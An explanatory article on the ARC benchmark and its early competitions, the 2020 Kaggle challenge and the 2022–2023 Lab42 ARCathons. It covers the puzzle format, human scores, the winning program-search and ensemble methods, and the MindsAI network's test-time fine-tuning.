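# The early ARC competitions: the 2020 Kaggle challenge and the Lab42 ARCathons

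## The ARC puzzles and the rules of the three contests

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a collection of 1,000 visual puzzles that test how well a person or program handles unfamiliar problems. François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras neural-network library, introduced it in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after some change, and the solver must work out the change and apply it to a new grid. Three public contests on ARC took place between 2020 and 2023. The first ran on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, and the Swiss institute Lab42 ran the other two under the name ARCathon. The best program in 2020 solved about a fifth of the unpublished puzzles, and the best in 2023 solved about a third. According to *PotARCin* (2026), AI reasoning models have since come close to saturating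 the original collection, now known as ARC-AGI-1.

### The tasks

An ARC puzzle, called a task, consists of a few demonstration pairs, each an input grid with its correct output grid, and one or more test inputs for which the solver must produce the outputs. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median task has three demonstration pairs. Grids range from a single cell to 30 by 30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colours.

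In *Fast and flexible*, Johnson, Vong and colleagues (2021) used an especially easy task to introduce volunteers to the format. Each input contains a red line and a cyan line. In each output, the red line extends horizontally, the cyan line extends vertically, and the place where they cross is yellow. The rule isn't written down, so the solver has to infer it from the demonstration pairs and then draw the output for a test input with the lines in different places.

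The solver chooses the height and width of the output grid and the colour of every cell, and gets credit only for an exact match. A grid with both lines in the right place but a red cell where they cross gets no credit. Under Chollet's original rules, if a task has two or three test inputs, the solver must get all of them right. He allowed three attempts per test input, to cover slightly ambiguous tasks and mistakes in filling in the grid. After each attempt, the solver learns only whether the answer was correct.

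This format is based on Chollet's definition of intelligence as "the efficiency with which a learning system turns experience and priors into skill" at unfamiliar tasks. Priors are what the system knows before it starts. A program that plays a game very well after millions of practice rounds is skilled, but most of that skill may come from the practice. A fair comparison of intelligence therefore has to hold practice and prior knowledge roughly equal.

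ARC is meant to do this by assuming only "core knowledge", a term from developmental psychology for basic concepts that all people share from early childhood. Solvers need to see that cells of one colour can form an object, that an object persists when something covers part of it, and that one object can stop another by touching it. They need to count and compare small numbers, and to recognise symmetry, rotation, and the difference between inside and outside. Some tasks are easier to understand if the solver sees a pattern as the path of something pursuing a goal. No task requires language or facts about the world. Chollet acknowledged that psychologists still dispute what knowledge is innate, and that ARC may not capture it correctly.

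He divided the corpus into 400 training tasks, 400 harder evaluation tasks and 200 tasks that he kept private. According to Lab42's *What is ARC?*, the Kaggle contest used 100 of the private tasks, the hidden test set, for scoring. Developers can use the training tasks to try out their programs and learn what kinds of concept ARC involves. The public evaluation tasks give a rough estimate of how a program will do on the hidden ones. ARC Prize (2024), the organisation that took over the contests after Lab42, cited anecdotal evidence that the public and private sets differ in difficulty for people.

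### Why ordinary supervised learning fails here

Supervised learning is the standard way to train a neural network to do one job. Developers show the network thousands or millions of examples with the right answers, adjust its internal numbers until its answers match, and then use it on new examples of the same job. An ARC task supplies about three examples, and many different rules will fit so few examples perfectly. A large network can therefore reproduce all the example outputs without finding the rule Chollet intended.

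Pooling the tasks does not help much. The 400 training tasks contain roughly 1,300 demonstration pairs, but those pairs illustrate hundreds of different rules, and Chollet meant the hidden test set to require new ones. A network that has learned the training rules but stays fixed afterward has no obvious way to learn another from three demonstrations.

Chollet also gave a formal account of the gap between fitting old cases and handling new ones. It uses algorithmic complexity, written H(s), which is the length of the shortest program that outputs s. H(s | t) is the length of the shortest program that outputs s when it has t to work from. Suppose that A is the shortest program that performs perfectly on the training cases, and B the shortest that performs well enough on the test cases. The "generalization difficulty" of the task is then

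H(B | A) / H(B).

If A already handles the test cases, the value is zero. The more A needs rewriting, the closer the value comes to one.

Chollet's illustration uses points on a line, with −0.75 labeled "false" and 0.15 labeled "true". One of the shortest programs that fits both points labels positive numbers "true" and all others "false". The next point, −0.1, is also "true", so the program gets it wrong. A longer program that stored both points and copied the label of the nearer one would have got it right. The simplest rule that fits the examples may therefore discard information that a later case requires. The formula explains what Chollet wanted the test to measure, but he did not calculate this quantity for any ARC task, so the formula is not evidence of how hard the tasks are.

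The case against supervised learning also depends on how different the tasks are, and on whether developers can make similar ones for practice. Chollet made most of the tasks by hand, because anyone who worked out the logic of a task-generating program could have solved everything it produced. But according to Lab42's page on the corpus, some types of task, such as filling an empty patch in a patterned grid, appear more than once, occasionally in both the public and the private sets. A developer who wrote a good patch-filling routine for the public tasks could therefore hope to use it again on the private ones.

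### How well people do

The several human scores cited for ARC come from different tasks and different kinds of people. Chollet's first check, in 2019, was only that the tasks were feasible. Three people with high IQs worked through them without communicating, and each task was solved by at least one of them, which gives little evidence of how an ordinary person would do.

Johnson and colleagues ran the first experiment with a broader group. They recruited 95 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and gave each of them 10 tasks from a pool of 40. The workers averaged 83.8% accuracy with three attempts allowed. The pool came from the easier training set, and the researchers left out tasks with more than one test input or with an output larger than 15 by 15 cells. The winning Kaggle program solved 57.5% of the same 40 tasks, far more than on the hidden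 test set, so the human figure probably also overstates how well people would do on that set. In *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2024) also called the figure a likely overestimate for the harder sets.

*H-ARC*, a much larger study by LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024), covered all 800 public tasks with 1,729 online workers, about ten or twelve per task. On average, they solved 76.2% of the training tasks and 64.2% of the evaluation tasks within three attempts, but only 47.8% of the evaluation tasks on the first attempt. About a quarter of the participants assigned evaluation tasks quit early and left incomplete data. Counting the tasks they skipped as failures would lower the 64.2% to 55.9%, and counting them as solved would raise it to 68.9%. Of the 800 tasks, 790 were solved by at least one participant.

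Human scores on the hidden test set are available for only two people. Chollet and colleagues report that these testers scored 97% and 98%, and that between them they solved every task. People can therefore solve the hidden tasks, but two testers are too few to represent the general public. LeGris and colleagues' 64.2% is a better guide to the average online worker, provided that the hidden tasks are about as hard as the public evaluation tasks. By either measure, people scored well above every program entered in the three contests.

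### The three contests

Chollet planned from the start to use the private tasks in public competitions. He worried that 1,000 tasks might overlap enough for a program to exploit a shortcut that required no intelligence, and he expected that many competitors would quickly find any such shortcut.

The prize money and the Kaggle team count in the table come from the ARC Prize Foundation's report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), and the ARCathon team counts come from an online history by ARC Prize.

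| Contest | Organisers | Dates | Prize money | Teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstraction and Reasoning Challenge | Chollet, on Kaggle | February to May 2020 | $20,000 | 913 |
| ARCathon 2022 | Chollet and Lab42 | Autumn 2022 to January 2023 | $100,000 | 118, from 47 countries |
| ARCathon 2023 | Chollet and Lab42 | 2023 | $100,000 | Over 265, from 65 countries |

The Kaggle dates fit two separate records. TechTalks (2020) reported on 19 February 2020 that the challenge had launched the previous week and that competitors had three months, and the contest tracker CLIST lists the challenge under 27 May. Competitors submitted code, which had to run within a time limit on tasks they never saw. They had three attempts at each test input, as in Chollet's original rules.

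Kaggle competitions commonly have two leaderboards. The public one shows scores on part of the test data during the contest, and the private one shows the final ranking, based on data for which competitors received no feedback. According to a competitor's account in Weights & Biases' *Thoughts on the ARC benchmark*, the ARC challenge had no private leaderboard, and all 100 hidden tasks counted towards the public one. Competitors could therefore keep whatever code raised their score on the tasks that would decide the prize. This created a risk of overfitting, so the final scores may overstate how well their programs would do on new tasks.

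This is one person's recollection, and the same essay wrongly gives the size of the whole corpus as 300 tasks. But its account of the scoring fits the result. The essay credits the winner with 21 solved, while the official score was 20.6%, which cannot be a whole number of tasks out of 100. If Kaggle counted test grids instead of tasks, 21 correct out of 102 would give that score, and 100 tasks would contain about 102 test grids if one or two had extra test inputs. The arithmetic supports a final score based on all 100 tasks. The essay is the only evidence that competitors saw that same score during the contest.

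In a press release issued in Davos on 25 May 2022, during the World Economic Forum's meeting there, Lab42 (2022) introduced itself as a new research institute devoted to human-level AI and said it would concentrate on problems that existing algorithms could not solve. Its founder, the Swiss AI entrepreneur Pascal Kaufmann, said that current systems could beat people at chess and other rule-based tasks but failed when they met something entirely new. Chollet had built ARC for a very similar reason. The institute formally opened on 1 July under the Mindfire Foundation, according to *Lab42* (2023), an article in the local newspaper, the Davoser Zeitung.

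The press release invited people to register by 1 July for an "ARC-2 Challenge", and promised to carve the names of the most successful participants in stone in the Swiss Alps. ARC 2 was also Chollet and Lab42's name for a planned successor to the corpus. They wanted members of the public to contribute the new tasks, with no type of task appearing twice. Once the set was complete, they planned to hold a yearly competition on it until a program solved more than 90% of its private tasks. In 2023, Lab42's page on the project still described both the task set and that competition as future plans. A second version of the corpus appeared in March 2025, under the name ARC-AGI-2.

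The contest Lab42 actually held in autumn 2022 went back to the original tasks. The Davoser Zeitung described it as a relaunch of Chollet's challenge and reported that the organisers chose the winners on 19 January 2023. ARC Prize later confirmed that the private evaluation set had not changed since 2019, and Chollet and colleagues plot the best scores on it from 2020 to 2024 as a single series. The results of the three contests are therefore comparable as far as the tasks are concerned.

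By 2024 the limit had fallen from three attempts per test input to two, and ARC Prize's history does not record which limit applied in the ARCathons. A third attempt probably makes a modest difference. In the experiment by LeGris and colleagues, it raised people's average on the evaluation tasks from 60.2% to 64.2%. A program that finds several plausible answers and has no way to choose between them might gain more or less than that, so a gap of two or three points between the 2020 scores and the later ones is weak evidence of a better method.

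## How the winning program of 2020 searched for answers

Johan Sokrates Wind won the Kaggle challenge under the name icecuber, with a program that solved 20.6% of the hidden test set. The program used no machine learning. Wind wrote a list of grid operations by hand, and for each task the program tried combinations of them until one turned every demonstration input into its output. This method is called program search, and the list of operations is a domain-specific language (DSL), a small programming language made for one kind of problem.

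### From a few grids to millions of candidates

*Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* (Bober-Irizar and Banerjee, 2024) describes the program step by step. Before the search starts, the program normalises the colours by renaming them according to a common scheme. If the important shape is green in one demonstration pair and blue in the next, giving both colours the same label lets a single operation handle both pairs. The program also guesses the size of the output grid, since an answer of the wrong size can't be correct.

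The DSL has 42 functions, such as cropping a grid, recolouring it or filling the inside of an object. Some functions have several variants. The one that erases a colour, for example, has a variant for each of the ten colours. Counting every variant separately gives 142 operations. Each takes one grid and returns one grid, so any operation can follow any other. The program builds chains of up to four operations. There are 142⁴ chains of four, or about 407 million. A fifth step would raise the number to 142⁵, or about 58 billion.

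Limiting the DSL to functions of a single grid keeps the search manageable. A function that combined two grids could take any two grids the program had already produced, and ten million grids make about 50 trillion pairs.

The program applies each operation to all of a task's inputs at once, including the test input. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee call the resulting set of grids, one for each input, a piece. The program stores the pieces in a graph and merges duplicates. Rotating a grid by 180 degrees twice restores it, so the program doesn't store the result again or try any of the 20,164 four-step chains of operations that begin that way. Merging leaves at most about 10 million pieces, or one for every 40 four-step chains. Pieces that match on the demonstration inputs but differ on the test input stay separate, because they give different answers to the task.

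Next, the program compares the pieces with the demonstration outputs. If a piece matches all of them, it already contains a candidate answer for the test input.

If no piece matches, the program can use the greedy stacker, which lays several pieces over one another and treats their empty cells as transparent. The stacker picks a random subset of the demonstration pairs and looks for pieces that match the cells earlier pieces have not matched. It tries to minimise the Hamming distance, the number of cells in which two grids differ. It is greedy because it takes the best piece available at each step, without checking whether a worse choice now would allow a better result later. Because it can combine grids, the stacker makes up for part of what the DSL lacks, but only after the search has finished.

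Finally, the program ranks its solutions by complexity, prefers the simpler ones, and submits the top three answers, the most the contest allowed.

### A small task worked by hand

This task and its two-operation DSL are invented for illustration. One operation flips a grid left to right, and the other turns every coloured cell red. In the table, B is a blue cell, R a red cell, and a dot an empty cell. A slash separates the two rows of each grid. The last column shows how many of the 16 cells in the two demonstration outputs are wrong.

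| Piece | Demonstration 1 | Demonstration 2 | Test | Wrong cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input, unchanged | `B... / BB..` | `.B.. / B...` | `BB.. / .B..` | 5 |
| Flipped | `...B / ..BB` | `..B. / ...B` | `..BB / ..B.` | 10 |
| Red | `R... / RR..` | `.R.. / R...` | `RR.. / .R..` | 10 |
| Flipped and red | `...R / ..RR` | `..R. / ...R` | `..RR / ..R.` | 5 |
| Correct output | `B..R / BBRR` | `.BR. / B..R` | To be found | |

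The two operations can be combined into 30 chains of one to four steps, but these chains produce only the four pieces in the table, and a fifth step would add no new ones. This is because flipping twice restores the input, turning a red grid red changes nothing, and the order of the two operations doesn't matter.

None of the four pieces matches the correct outputs, so the stacker tries combining them. The unchanged input and the flipped red grid tie for the fewest wrong cells. If the stacker starts with the unchanged input, only the red cells on the right are still wrong, and the flipped red grid supplies exactly those. Laying one over the other reproduces both demonstration outputs. The same overlay on the test grids gives `BBRR / .BR.`, which is the right answer if the rule is "add a red mirror image".

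### Where such a search fails

Bober-Irizar and Banerjee divide the failures of program search into three classes. The DSL may be unable to express the rule, the search may stop before it reaches a working program, or a program may fit all the demonstration pairs and still produce the wrong test output.

*A Divide, Align & Conquer Strategy For Program Synthesis* (Witt, Dumančić and colleagues, 2023) gives evidence that Wind's program depended heavily on having the right functions. The researchers ran it on the 400 training tasks with a limit of two minutes per task, and it solved 186 (47%). When they cut its 42 functions to the 30 that corresponded to operations in their own program, BEN, its score fell below 25%. Although the 12 removed functions were not a random sample, the program lost nearly half its successes without them.

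Some of Wind's functions served only one or a few tasks. Witt and colleagues mention one that makes objects fall and another that finds a shortest path, and argue that such functions moved the hard part of the work from the program to its developer. That seems right for the shortest-path function but less so for the other, since falling is close to the elementary physics that ARC tasks assume. Another function, `cutPickMax`, cuts a grid into parts and picks the largest. The DSL already had separate functions for cutting and picking, so Wind presumably combined them to save a step in the chain.

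Saving steps matters because each extra step multiplies the number of chains by 142. Witt and colleagues describe a task that requires eight colour swaps. Wind's DSL allows about 170 quadrillion chains of eight operations, far too many to try. BEN splits the grids into objects, matches the objects in the input with those in the output, and searches for a short program for each match. It solved the task with eight one-step searches. BEN solved only 90 of the 400 training tasks, but these included some that Wind's program missed.

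Another remedy is to try the most likely programs first. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee adapted DreamCoder, a program-search system in which a neural network estimates which operations a task will need. The network cut the number of programs tried before finding a solution about tenfold. A reduction of that size would not be enough for Wind's program to search even one step further. Their version of DreamCoder solved 70 training tasks, and Wind's program solved 66 of them. Their DSL borrowed many operations from Wind's, which probably explains much of the overlap.

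Xu, Khalil and Sanner (2022), in *Graphs, Constraints, and Search for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, reduced the search much further. Their program, ARGA, turns each grid into a graph whose nodes are objects, such as groups of touching cells of the same colour. An operation selects objects by colour, size or neighbours, then moves, recolours or extends them, so "paint every object of six cells red" is a single operation. ARGA works first on the partial result closest to the demonstration outputs. It also skips operations that conflict with the demonstration pairs. For example, if the grey objects never move, ARGA won't try to move them.

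Xu and colleagues compared the two programs on 160 public tasks that involve changing objects. ARGA solved 57 and Wind's program solved 64. On the tasks it solved, ARGA examined an average of 7,505 candidates before finding the solution, while Wind's program examined 2,249,925. The averages differ by a factor of about 300, though Xu and colleagues describe the difference as three orders of magnitude. The averages exclude the tasks each program failed, so they don't show how many candidates the programs examined in unsuccessful searches. Wind's program was still faster, taking 77 seconds per solved task against ARGA's 179, partly because Wind wrote it in C++, which runs faster than the Python used for ARGA.

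ARGA searched far more efficiently but did not solve more tasks. Xu and colleagues blame its small DSL of 11 transformations, which they developed from only some of the 160 tasks. If they are right, ARGA was limited mainly by the rules it could express, and a longer search would have helped little.

In the same comparison, Wind's program matched every demonstration output on 79 of the 160 tasks and got the test output right on 64. ARGA matched every demonstration output on 63 tasks and got the test output right on 57. Xu and colleagues conclude that Wind's program often overfitted, meaning that it found rules that worked only for the examples.

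The difference of 15 tasks understates how often the program matched all the demonstrations but failed the test, because it sometimes got a test right without matching them all. This happened on at least five recolouring tasks, where it had 28 correct test answers but only 23 complete matches, possibly because the stacker works from a subset of the demonstration pairs. On tasks that involved moving or extending objects, the program matched all the demonstrations 56 times but got only 36 test answers right, so at least 20 of those matches led to wrong answers. Xu and colleagues counted only the program's top-ranked answer. With the three answers allowed in the contest, it would probably have solved some of these tasks.

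Fixing one kind of failure can make the others worse. A larger DSL can express more rules, but it takes longer to search and produces more wrong programs that happen to fit. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee describe an extreme case, a solver that generates random programs in Python, a general-purpose language. Python can express the rule of every ARC task, but the solver would run out of time on most of them. Many of the programs that did fit would simply contain a copy of the demonstration outputs.

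### Why the public scores are so much higher

In later tests, Wind's program did much better on the public tasks than on the hidden ones. The test conditions varied, so small differences between the rows mean little.

| Test | Tasks | Solved | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle challenge | Hidden test set | 20.6% | Three answers, contest time limit |
| Bober-Irizar and Banerjee | 400 training | 209 (52%) | Three answers |
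| Bober-Irizar and Banerjee | 400 evaluation | 160 (40%) | Three answers |
| Witt and colleagues | 400 training | 186 (47%) | First solution found, two minutes per task |
| Xu and colleagues | 160 object tasks | 64 (40%) | Top-ranked answer only, no contest time limit |

The most likely reason for the gap is that Wind designed the functions by solving public tasks by hand. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee report that Wind wrote solutions to 100 of the harder evaluation tasks, while Xu and colleagues give a total of 200 ARC tasks. Both papers cite Wind's documentation, but neither breaks down its count. They could both be right if the 200 tasks included the 100 evaluation tasks.

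Either way, the public tasks were no longer a fair test of how the program would handle new ones. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee found that most of the other systems they tested solved two to four times as many training tasks as evaluation tasks. Wind's program solved only 1.3 times as many, and they suggest that the hand-solved tasks partly explain why it did so well on the harder evaluation set.

A rough calculation suggests that the tasks Wind solved by hand may not fully explain why the program did better on the evaluation tasks than on the hidden ones. If Wind solved 100 evaluation tasks by hand, and the program solved the other 300 at the same rate as the hidden tasks, it would have solved about 62 of those 300. The remaining 98 successes would have to come from the 100 tasks Wind had worked on. That is possible but seems unlikely, because a solution written by hand may need more than four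 steps. The hidden tasks may also have been harder, or the later test may have allowed more computing time.

Even 20.6% may be too high, because competitors could tune their programs to the hidden test set during the contest. Basaldúa (2020), another competitor, points out in *Formal Fields* that teams could submit three times a day for three months. That allowed about 270 submissions per team, and Basaldúa concludes that by the end the hidden tasks "were not really unseen". Basaldúa also reports that Wind spent time guessing what ideas the hidden tasks might contain and adding them to the DSL. The published accounts don't show how much Wind relied on these guesses and how much on using the leaderboard to find out what worked.

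### The other leading entries

*Awesome ARC (Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus)*, a community list of ARC resources, lists the second- and third-place entries as solving 19 hidden tasks each, two fewer than Wind's program, and another contestant's program as solving 14. A different choice of 100 tasks could easily have reversed the two-task lead.

According to Weights & Biases, competitors tried genetic algorithms, vision models and several other methods, but all of them needed hand-coded concepts. The top teams independently wrote DSLs with many of the same operations, such as cutting out parts of a grid, recolouring them, checking for symmetry, and moving or copying objects. The essay also describes its author's own DSL and simple search in Python, which solved 20 training tasks but only one hidden task. Winning with this approach therefore also required a wide range of functions and very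 fast code.

Basaldúa's program used Monte Carlo tree search, which spends more time on the branches that look most promising, and it learned from solved examples which branches those were. It was ready only four days before the deadline. In 70 hours of running, it solved 22 public tasks that were not among its examples.

According to Xu and colleagues, the second-place team, Alejandro de Miquel, Roderic Corominas and Yuji Ariyasu, processed the grids first and then ran a search similar to Wind's. The third-place entry, by Ilia Larchenko and Vlad Golubev, combined separate solvers, but Larchenko describes a systematic method for one part of it in *abstract_reasoning*. Basaldúa therefore undersells this entry when he dismisses all but Wind's as a combination of "whatever worked".

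Larchenko wrote 32 solvers for different types of task, such as connecting dots, repairing a mosaic or pulling blocks towards a source of gravity. The solvers could describe colours and regions by their role. For example, a rule could refer to "the least common colour" instead of red, so it still worked when the colours changed from one grid to the next. Each solver listed all the rules that turned the first demonstration input into its output, then kept only those that also worked on the other pairs.

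Larchenko's program also removed duplicates. If every grid in a task has four colours, "the least common colour" and "the fourth most common colour" mean the same thing, so the program kept only one. It could ignore a demonstration pair, in case the pair contained a mistake or showed a different case from the test. Larchenko's part of the entry solved 138 training tasks and 96 evaluation tasks.

Golubev used machine learning for tasks in which the output is a rectangle cropped from the input. For each task, the program measured features of the grids and used that task's demonstration pairs to train a decision tree, a model that reaches a prediction through a series of simple tests. The tree predicted the rectangle's position, width and height. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee report that this method solved 7% of the hidden tasks. Cropping is much easier for machine learning than drawing a whole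 grid because there are far fewer possible answers. A 30 by 30 input contains 216,225 rectangles, while a 30 by 30 output can be coloured in 10⁹⁰⁰ ways.

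## The ARCathons of 2022 and 2023: from combined search programs to a neural network

The record on the hidden test set rose from 20.6% in 2020 to about 34% in early 2024. Most of the rise came from ensembles, which combined several existing programs. A neural network matched the best ensembles in the 2023 contest and passed them soon afterwards.

### The 2022 contest

The Davoser Zeitung reported that a student from ETH Zurich, a Swiss technical university, won the first ARCathon. Mirus Software AG, a company in Davos, came second, and a Danish iOS developer came third. The newspaper did not name the student, but ARC Prize lists Michael Hodel as the winner. According to *MADIL* (2025), a paper about a different ARC solver, Hodel won with brute-force search, as Wind had.

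Lab42 had asked for new algorithms, but the new ones probably solved few tasks. The newspaper gave no scores, but *Awesome ARC (Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus)* lists the program in Hodel's public code as solving 6 hidden tasks, compared with 21 for Wind's program. The winning program may have been a different one, because ARC Prize dates Hodel's work on the public program's DSL to after the contest.

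James Ainooson of Vanderbilt University tied for fourth place with a search program based on a DSL called the Visual Imagery Reasoning Language (VIMRL). A VIMRL program is a list of commands that run in order. Ainooson and colleagues (2023) explain in *An Approach for Solving Tasks on the Abstract Reasoning Corpus* that some of its functions choose their own settings through a small search on the task. For example, if a rule involves two recolourings with ten possible colours each, searching over both colours together means trying up to 100 combinations, but there are only 20 options to check if each function can choose its own colour first. This works only when a function can identify the right colour before the rest of the program has been found.

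### Combining existing programs

Combining programs helps when they fail on different tasks. Phil Dhingra combined the first- and third-place Kaggle entries after the contest had closed, and *Awesome ARC* reports that the ensemble solved 29 hidden tasks. Alone, the two programs had solved 21 and 19. If Dhingra left them essentially unchanged, the third-place program must have solved at least 8 tasks that Wind's first-place program missed. A team called armo also reached 29 with an ensemble.

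This was the record when the first ARCathon began. After the contest, Lab42 and Hodel combined existing solutions again and raised the record above 30%, according to the Davoser Zeitung. *Awesome ARC* lists Hodel's ensemble at 31 tasks. The new record was therefore separate from Hodel's winning contest score.

Adding more programs does not guarantee a higher score, because the ensemble may submit only two or three answers for each test input. An ensemble of two programs can submit one answer from each, but an ensemble of twenty needs a good way to choose among their answers. Chollet and colleagues report that an ensemble of all the 2020 entries could have reached 49%. The ensembles built by 2023 scored well below that.

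### Hodel's DSL

Hodel's DSL has 160 functions, according to *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026). They include functions that find objects, transform grids, measure distances, select the most common colour, and join two functions into one. According to the documentation of a later version, *Domain Specific Language for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC-DSL-LLM)*, Hodel wanted the language to be able to express the solution to any ARC task with relatively few functions, each useful for many tasks. To show that this was feasible, Hodel wrote a program for each of the 400 training tasks.

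Hodel designed the DSL using only the training tasks. *CodeIt* (2024), which describes a language model that writes programs in this DSL, contrasts this with Wind's use of the evaluation tasks. The public evaluation set is therefore a fairer test of programs that use Hodel's functions than of Wind's.

*Capturing Sparks of Abstraction for the ARC Challenge* (Andrews, 2024) reproduces one of Hodel's solutions. The task is to fill in black areas enclosed by other colours. `I` is the input grid and `O` is the output.

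| Line of the program | What it does |
|---|---|
| `x1 = objects(I, T, F, F)` | Splits the grid into objects, including the background |
| `x2 = colorfilter(x1, ZERO)` | Keeps the black objects |
| `x3 = rbind(bordering, I)` | Makes a test for whether an object touches the edge of this grid |
| `x4 = compose(flip, x3)` | Reverses the test |
| `x5 = mfilter(x2, x4)` | Keeps the cells of black objects that do not touch the edge |
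| `O = fill(I, FOUR, x5)` | Fills those cells with a new colour |

A person who knows the rule can write these six lines fairly easily, but a blind search would struggle to find them. There are 160⁶, or about 17 trillion, ways to choose six functions in order from 160, before counting each function's settings. A search can skip many of these sequences because they make no sense, since a function that filters objects can't work on a colour. Even so, a DSL with a single function for filling enclosed areas would make the task far easier.

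A better DSL speeds up a search mainly by shortening the programs that the search has to find. Adding one operation to Wind's 142 creates only about 3% more four-step chains to search, while allowing a fifth step adds far more chains. Strictly, the search grows exponentially with the length of the program, although *MADIL* describes it as growing exponentially with the number of functions.

This helps explain how Hodel's DSL could express the rules of all 400 training tasks while the program built on it solved only 6 hidden tasks. General functions can express more rules than specialised ones, but they require longer programs.

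In the contests of 2022 and 2023, ensembles raised the record from 21 tasks to 31. The step to 29 used only programs from 2020. Hodel's ensemble, whose contents are not fully known, may have included a solver based on his new DSL, but it added only two tasks. These scores do not support the claim by Chollet and colleagues that progress after 2020 came mainly from better DSLs, among which they single out Hodel's.

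### How the MindsAI network worked

Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman, competing as MindsAI, trained a language model to generate the output grid directly. *Don't Throw the Baby Out with the Bathwater* (Cole and Osman, 2025) describes the method. They started from LongT5, an existing model that can process long texts, and converted each task into text, using a number for each colour and spaces to separate the rows of a grid. The model took the demonstration pairs and the test input together as input, then generated the numbers of the output grid one after another.

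They first trained the model on a large collection of ARC-like tasks, together with computer code and ordinary language. Programs generated many of the tasks, including patterns with a damaged patch to repair, counting exercises, and grids whose cells change according to simple local rules. Some of these programs applied functions from DSLs, including the one Wind built by hand for his 2020 search, and the model learned to name the functions as well as draw the result.

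Cole and Osman then continued to train the network during the test so that it could adapt to the rule of each new task. This method, called test-time fine-tuning, works because the demonstration pairs include correct answers.

Suppose a hidden task has three demonstration pairs, A, B and C. The program sets C aside and makes a smaller task, with A and B as the demonstration pairs and C's input as the test input. C's output is the right answer, so the program can train on this smaller task. It can do the same with A or B set aside.

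The program then makes altered copies of these small tasks by swapping the colours, rotating or flipping all the grids, and reordering the demonstration pairs. If the hidden rule is that grey blocks fall to the bottom, a copy might show green blocks moving to the left, but a single rule still connects every input in the copy with its output. A task with three pairs and four colours can yield up to 241,920 versions: three choices of the pair to set aside, two orders for the others, eight orientations and 5,040 ways to assign the colours. The program briefly trains the network on a selection of these versions, adjusting all its weights, and then attempts the real test input.

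The last stage is voting. The program gives the network several rotated and flipped copies of the task, returns each answer to the original orientation, and chooses the grid that appears most often. If eight copies produce one grid three times and five other grids once each, the program chooses the first grid. Fine-tuning also uses recoloured copies, but the published voting method does not. Cole and Osman argue that voting works because a task has only one correct answer and many possible wrong ones, so mistakes tend to differ from one another. Voting would not help with a mistake that the network makes in every orientation.

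Voting also makes up for the network's inability to check its answers against the demonstration pairs. Wind's program could run its candidates on those pairs, but the network outputs only the test grid, so there is no program to run. Cole and Osman tried training their model to write programs, but in early trials it did worse than the model that output grids.

### What each part added

Cole and Osman tested the parts of the method on the hidden test set. Each run had two hours on a single graphics processor and two attempts per task.

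| Network | Training on ARC-like and other data | Alone | With voting | With fine-tuning and voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | About 10% | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| Base | Full | 5% | 13% | 39% |
| Large | About 10% | 10% | 18% | 26% |

For the fully trained base network, voting raised the score from 5% to 13%, and fine-tuning raised it again to 39%. Cole and Osman describe these as boosts of 260% and 300%, meaning the score became 2.6 times and then 3 times as high. Some of the first gain may come from beam search, which the runs with voting also used. Beam search keeps several partly drawn grids as candidates instead of committing to one number at a time. Cole and Osman did not report a run with fine-tuning but no voting, so the 26-point gain is what fine-tuning added to a system that already used voting.

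The base and large networks both scored above 11% with voting alone, although Chollet and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that no network of this kind had done so without test-time training. Both networks still scored lower than Wind's program.

Earlier training mattered too. The large network outscored the base network before fine-tuning but finished 13 points behind it afterward, having seen only about a tenth of the training data. Cole and Osman did not test a base network with the shorter training, but it would presumably have scored between the small network's 12% and the large network's 26%. If so, the full training added at least 13 points to the base network's score. Fine-tuning on a few pairs therefore seems to work best in a network already trained extensively on ARC-like tasks, so it is unclear how much of the network's skill on a hidden task is new.

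These measurements are of a later system than the one the team entered in 2023. The 39% score is higher than any the team had reached by early 2024, and Cole and Osman say only that "an early version" of the approach won the ARCathon. Chollet and colleagues confirm that MindsAI was already using test-time fine-tuning in 2023. Neither paper states when the team introduced voting.

In early 2024, MindsAI began training on RE-ARC, Hodel's set of programs that generate new examples of the 400 training tasks. Hodel joined the team for the 2024 competition, so neither RE-ARC nor Hodel's work on the team can explain the 2023 result.

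### The 2023 standings and the record

According to ARC Prize, MindsAI shared first place in the second ARCathon with Team SM (Somayyeh Gholami and Mehran Kazeminia), and both teams scored 30%. *Awesome ARC* lists a 2023 program by Kazeminia as an ensemble that solved 31 tasks. If this was Team SM's entry, MindsAI's neural network tied with a combination of older methods.

The tie also left the record roughly unchanged since January. *Abstract Visual Reasoning Enabled by Language* (Camposampiero et al., 2023) had already described leading solutions as ensembles of hand-built searches that scored up to 30%.

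Four figures are in circulation for the best score around this time: 30%, 31.4%, 33% and 34%. They mostly belong to different dates.

| Date | Score | Solver |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | 20.6% | Wind's program |
| Between the Kaggle contest and the first ARCathon | About 29% | Ensembles of existing programs |
| January 2023 | Just above 30% | Ensemble by Hodel and Lab42 |
| 2023 contest result | 30% | Team SM and MindsAI, tied |
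| End of the 2023 contest | 33% | MindsAI |
| Early 2024 | 34% | MindsAI |

Chollet and colleagues report that MindsAI had reached 33% by the end of the contest, while ARC Prize lists its score in the same contest as 30%. The simplest explanation is that the team improved its program shortly after the official result, though neither Chollet and colleagues nor ARC Prize say so.

Some of the remaining differences may come from how people counted. Wind's 20.6% suggests that the hidden test set has 102 test grids. If so, 31 correct grids give 30.4% and 34 give 33.3%, and the "31 tasks" and "34 tasks" in *Awesome ARC* could be the same results as the 30% and 33% reported elsewhere. Chollet and colleagues plot records of 31.4% and 34.3%, which match 32 and 35 correct grids, one more in each case. On this reading, the network beat the best ensemble by about three grids.

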